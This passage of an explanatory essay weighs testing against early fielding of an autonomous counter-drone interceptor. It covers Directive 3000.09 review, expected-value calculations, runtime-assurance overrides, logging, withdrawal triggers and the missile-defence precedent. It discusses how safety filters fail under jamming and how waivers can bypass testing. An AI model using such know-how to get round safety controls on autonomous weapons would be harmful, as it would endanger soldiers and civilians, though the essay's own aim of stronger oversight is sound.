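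The interceptor would probably not need this review. If the soldier picks out one attacker and launches at it, the interceptor is semi-autonomous and exempt. If the soldier only authorises the launch and the camera picks the target, the interceptor is autonomous. It is then exempt only if a soldier can stop it in flight and it defends a staffed site against equipment, such as drones, in very fast or very large attacks. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that armies sometimes run a technically autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one through procedure alone. A new standing order could therefore change the interceptor's category without any change to its software.

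The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need, but the directive's section on testing has no such exception. Under Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*, the Pentagon must tell Congress about any waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. As far as outsiders can tell, the review has seldom mattered. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

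These rules may be about to change, if they haven't already. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days of 5 June, and yearly reviews after that. In the week of the 3 September deadline, the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI mandate* still described the update as due, so it is worth checking whether a new version has replaced the 2023 text before relying on it. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the Pentagon must notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days.

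Congress may also write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee's draft defence act would do this and also require fail-safes, records of how a weapon selected its targets, and a central database of failures and near misses.

### What a test is worth

Suppose that, compared with not fielding the interceptor at all, a good one is worth 10 to the army and a bad one costs 30. A bad interceptor can do more harm than a good one does good, because it might hit a friendly aircraft, and soldiers who trust it might give up their guns. The official thinks there is an 80% chance that the interceptor is good. Fielding it now is worth

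0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2.

Now suppose a test that costs 1 would settle the question. The army would field the interceptor only if it were good, so testing first is worth

0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7.

The official's 80% confidence that the drone is a good one needs as much scrutiny as the test. Fielding the drone now breaks even at 75%, so an official who is only slightly less confident should refuse. If the official is only 59% sure that all five premises behind the simulated record hold, and the failure of any one would make the drone a bad one, fielding it now has an expected value of −6.4.

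Delay reduces the value of testing. Suppose a good interceptor provides its value of 10 evenly over ten months, and then the enemy makes it obsolete. A three-month test leaves seven months of use, so testing first is worth 0.8 × 7 − 1 = 4.6. With a seven-month test, testing first is worth only 1.4, less than the 2 from fielding now, so the army should field the interceptor now. The two choices are worth the same when the test takes six and a quarter months.

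A weak test helps less because it passes some bad drones and may fail some good ones. If it passes a good drone with probability a and a bad one with probability b, testing first is worth

0.8 × a × 10 − 0.2 × b × 30 − 1.

A test that passed 99% of good drones and 78% of bad ones would be worth 2.2, barely more than no test. These are the same rates as in the earlier ten-engagement check of the simulator. A pass would raise the official's confidence only from 80% to about 84%.

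| Choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Field now | 2.0 |
| Decisive test, no delay | 7.0 |
| Decisive test, three-month delay | 4.6 |
| Decisive test, seven-month delay | 1.4 |
| Weak test, no delay | 2.2 |
| Decisive test, but the army fields the drone whatever the result | 1.0 |

The last row describes an army that has already placed its orders. It pays for the test and gets nothing back.

Nobody will know the values 10 and 30 precisely, but an official can vary them to see which guesses affect the decision. If the harm from a bad interceptor were only 10, fielding now would be worth 6, and running a decisive test first would be worth 7 if it caused no delay. If the test delayed fielding by three months, testing first would be worth only 4.6, so the army should field the interceptor immediately. How long to test therefore depends largely on how much harm a bad interceptor could do.

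### Releasing the interceptor in stages

An army can also limit the harm by releasing the interceptor for only a few tasks in a few places. In its guidebook on autonomous systems, the Department of Defense recommends both task-based certification and runtime assurance. In task-based certification, the army approves a system for one task at a time. It might first approve the interceptor for use against single, slow attackers in daylight, then against fast ones, then at dusk.

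Each approval limits the conditions in which the system may be used, such as which depots it can defend, how much wind is acceptable, and whether friendly aircraft can be nearby. Soldiers under attack will forget some of these limits, so engineers should build as many as they can into the system. For example, they can prevent a launcher from firing when its wind gauge reads above 10 metres per second.

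Runtime assurance applies the same idea in flight. A small, simple program, like the filter tested on the X-62A, overrides the control policy when it is about to break a safety limit. The interceptor has no safety pilot, so this program might be all that keeps it away from the barracks. Many times a second, it would

1. read the drone's position, speed and direction;
2. work out how much room the drone needs to stop;
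3. compare that with the distance to a forbidden zone around the barracks;
4. let the control policy's command through if there is enough room, and otherwise brake and climb.

It takes over when

d ≤ v·t + v²/(2a) + e,

where d is the distance to the zone, v is the speed towards it, t is the reaction time, a is the braking deceleration and e is the possible error in the drone's position. At 50 metres per second, with a tenth of a second to react, braking at 10 metres per second squared and a 5-metre position error, that is 5 + 125 + 5 = 135 metres.

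This rule is easy to test because it has few inputs, but it can fail if those inputs are wrong. If jamming increases the position error to 40 metres and the program still assumes 5, the drone may enter the zone before it stops. The method also suits only dangers that engineers can write down as a simple rule, such as "stay out of this area". A rule like "don't ram a friendly drone" needs a program that can recognise friendly drones, so the hard problem remains.

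The safety program will also prevent some wins. If it breaks off one in ten of the engagements that the interceptor would have won, the win rate falls from 82% to about 74%, and its lower bound falls below the requirement. Testers therefore need to measure the win rate with the program switched on.

**Logging.** The army should record every launch, including the software version, camera images, commands, any override and the result. A drone that rams its target destroys its own recorder, so it has to transmit the data before impact. Overrides and near misses are especially useful because they are more common than accidents. The Department of Defense continues operational testing of AI-enabled systems after they enter service, and without logs the testers would have little data.

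Commanders should agree on the triggers for withdrawal before the first launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad week. One entry into the forbidden zone, or one attack on a friendly aircraft, should ground every interceptor with the same software. The army could also suspend use after five or more ordinary losses in a block of ten engagements. If the real win rate is 82%, this would happen by chance in about 2% of blocks. If the enemy learned the late turn and the win rate fell to 27%, the first full block would trigger a suspension 97% of the time. A fall to 60% would do so only 37% of the time, so the army also needs to track losses over a longer run of engagements to catch gradual decline. Somebody on site must have the authority to stop launches without asking the programme office.

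**Retesting.** After the initial operational test, Directive 3000.09 requires testing any change to confirm that it hasn't weakened critical safety features, using simulation and other automated tools wherever feasible. Weapons that need the senior review need a new one if their algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. An approval can therefore lapse because of new enemy countermeasures, even if the company hasn't changed the system.

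| Change to the interceptor or the threat | Tests to repeat, at a minimum |
|---|---|
| New map of the forbidden zone | Ground check of the map and a flight towards the boundary |
| New camera supplier | Detection ranges, then a sample of matched live trials |
| Newly trained control policy | Audit for false wins, newly trained attackers, live trials |
| Attackers begin to turn late | Simulated and live engagements against the turn |

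This is hard to combine with the directive's requirement for rapid reprogramming, because a company that sends new software to every depot overnight can make most of the live evidence out of date. The army could send each update to one depot first and keep the previous version ready to reinstall.

### Fielding early and learning in use

The Pentagon's current leaders think it has been testing too long. The Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, issued an AI strategy on 9 January. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth wrote in it that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that the strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows AI delivery.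 Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than statute, so the board could presumably waive even its testing rules. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in testing and evaluation "are now treated as operational risks".

A memo of 5 November 2026 applies this thinking to weapons like the interceptor. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to a central task force.

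Recording the harm from delay is sensible, since the calculation above uses it and test agencies have little reason to estimate it. But an official who has to report every refusal, but not the risk of every approval, will approve too many systems, so the same form should cover both. The memo also deals largely with drones over American bases, where a stray interceptor could hit a civilian, so a bad system may do more harm there than at the front.

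Others dispute that testing causes the delay. Michael Gilmore, who ran DOT&E from 2009 to 2017, argued in its annual reports that programmes were usually late because of faults in the weapons, which testing had only revealed. Skipping the tests would leave soldiers to find those faults. The Senate committee's draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but it would also have DOT&E ensure that they work against adaptive enemies in realistic conditions. The White House's June memorandum likewise calls for both faster adoption and rigorous testing. Human Rights Watch (2023) calls Directive 3000.09 an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks, which more testing alone wouldn't resolve.

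Much of this disagreement comes down to how quickly a bad system does its damage. Suppose the army fields the interceptor at ten depots straight away and runs the three-month test at the same time. If a bad interceptor's cost of 30 builds up evenly over the ten months, the army loses only 9 before it withdraws the drone. The plan is worth

0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 9 − 1 = 5.2,

which beats the 4.6 from testing first. If the whole cost comes at once, as when a drone flies into a barracks, the plan is worth only 1.

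Fielding at one depot and holding back the other nine for three months reduces the worst loss to 3, even if it comes at once. That plan is worth 0.8 × (1 + 9 × 0.7) − 0.2 × 3 − 1 = 4.2, nearly as much as testing first. It is attractive when a test range can't reproduce the real enemy, although one quiet depot may not see enough attacks in three months to show whether the system works.

There is therefore a strong case for fielding the interceptor early to learn how often it wins, because a miss leaves the army little worse off than having no interceptor. The case is weak for learning whether the drone attacks friendly aircraft or flies into buildings, so an army in a hurry should finish the safety tests first and improve its estimate of the win rate in use. The logs and triggers must also work from the first day, because an army that drops them to save time takes the risks of early fielding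 without getting the information.

### Missile defence and other untestable systems

Some systems can't have a decisive live test, whatever the budget. For example, America's Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is designed to fire interceptors from silos in Alaska and California at long-range missiles in space. A fully realistic test would need a salvo of an enemy's own missiles, with the enemy's actual decoys.

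President George W. Bush announced in December 2002 that the United States would begin fielding the system in 2004. North Korea was developing long-range missiles, the United States had no defence against them, and the administration argued that it could start with a limited system and improve it later. The first interceptors went into silos in Alaska in July 2004. At about that time, DOT&E reported that nobody could adequately validate the system's models because the system was too immature. A decade later, it was still reporting that it could not quantify the system's effectiveness without accredited models.

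Flight tests could not supply the missing evidence. By the end of 2023 the system had hit its target in 12 of about 20 intercept tests. Even if the tests had been identical, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. But they spanned more than two decades, several versions of the interceptor and targets of varying difficulty.

Fielding it was still defensible because the threat was grave, no alternative existed, and nobody could stage the real attack. Also, if an interceptor misses, the warhead lands where it would have landed anyway, so a failure does little extra harm unless leaders took more risks because they trusted the system. Critics can fairly reply that leaders might take those risks, and that the money could have bought other defences.

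But an army can't use the precedent to justify presenting a simulated success rate as the system's real one, which DOT&E declined to do, or skipping tests that are possible. In intercept tests in December 2004 and February 2005, after the army had begun fielding the system, the interceptor never left its silo. An attempt to launch was enough to find those faults, without an enemy missile or a model of one.

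The case for calling the supply-depot interceptor untestable is much weaker. Target drones are cheap, and about 75 matched live engagements would be enough for a useful estimate. Only a few conditions cannot be tested live, such as a mass raid with the enemy's newest drones. For those, the release document should state that the win rate is unknown, and commanders should keep another defence at the depot.

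### Grounds for refusal

An emergency can justify overriding some of these grounds. The official should then record the reason, the limits on use and the date on which the approval expires. Otherwise, the official should refuse to field the interceptor, or send it back for more work, if

- nobody wrote down the simulator's intended use and acceptable error before seeing the results;
- the version the army will field differs from the tested one in its control policy, camera or safety program, and nobody has repeated the relevant tests;
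- the company has withheld live results, or the scores of versions it rejected;
- the lower bound on the win rate is below 72%, and only simulated wins in unvalidated conditions suggest otherwise;
- testers have tried only scripted attackers, or have found a winning tactic that the enemy could easily copy and the company hasn't fixed;
- a single unresolved defeater, such as the attacker's wake, could bring the drone below 72%, and a few flights would settle it;
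- the only evidence against a catastrophic accident is that none has happened yet;
- the legal review is unfinished;
- nobody at the depot has both the authority and the means to stop launches;
- an affordable test could still change the decision, and would be worth more than the delay it causes.
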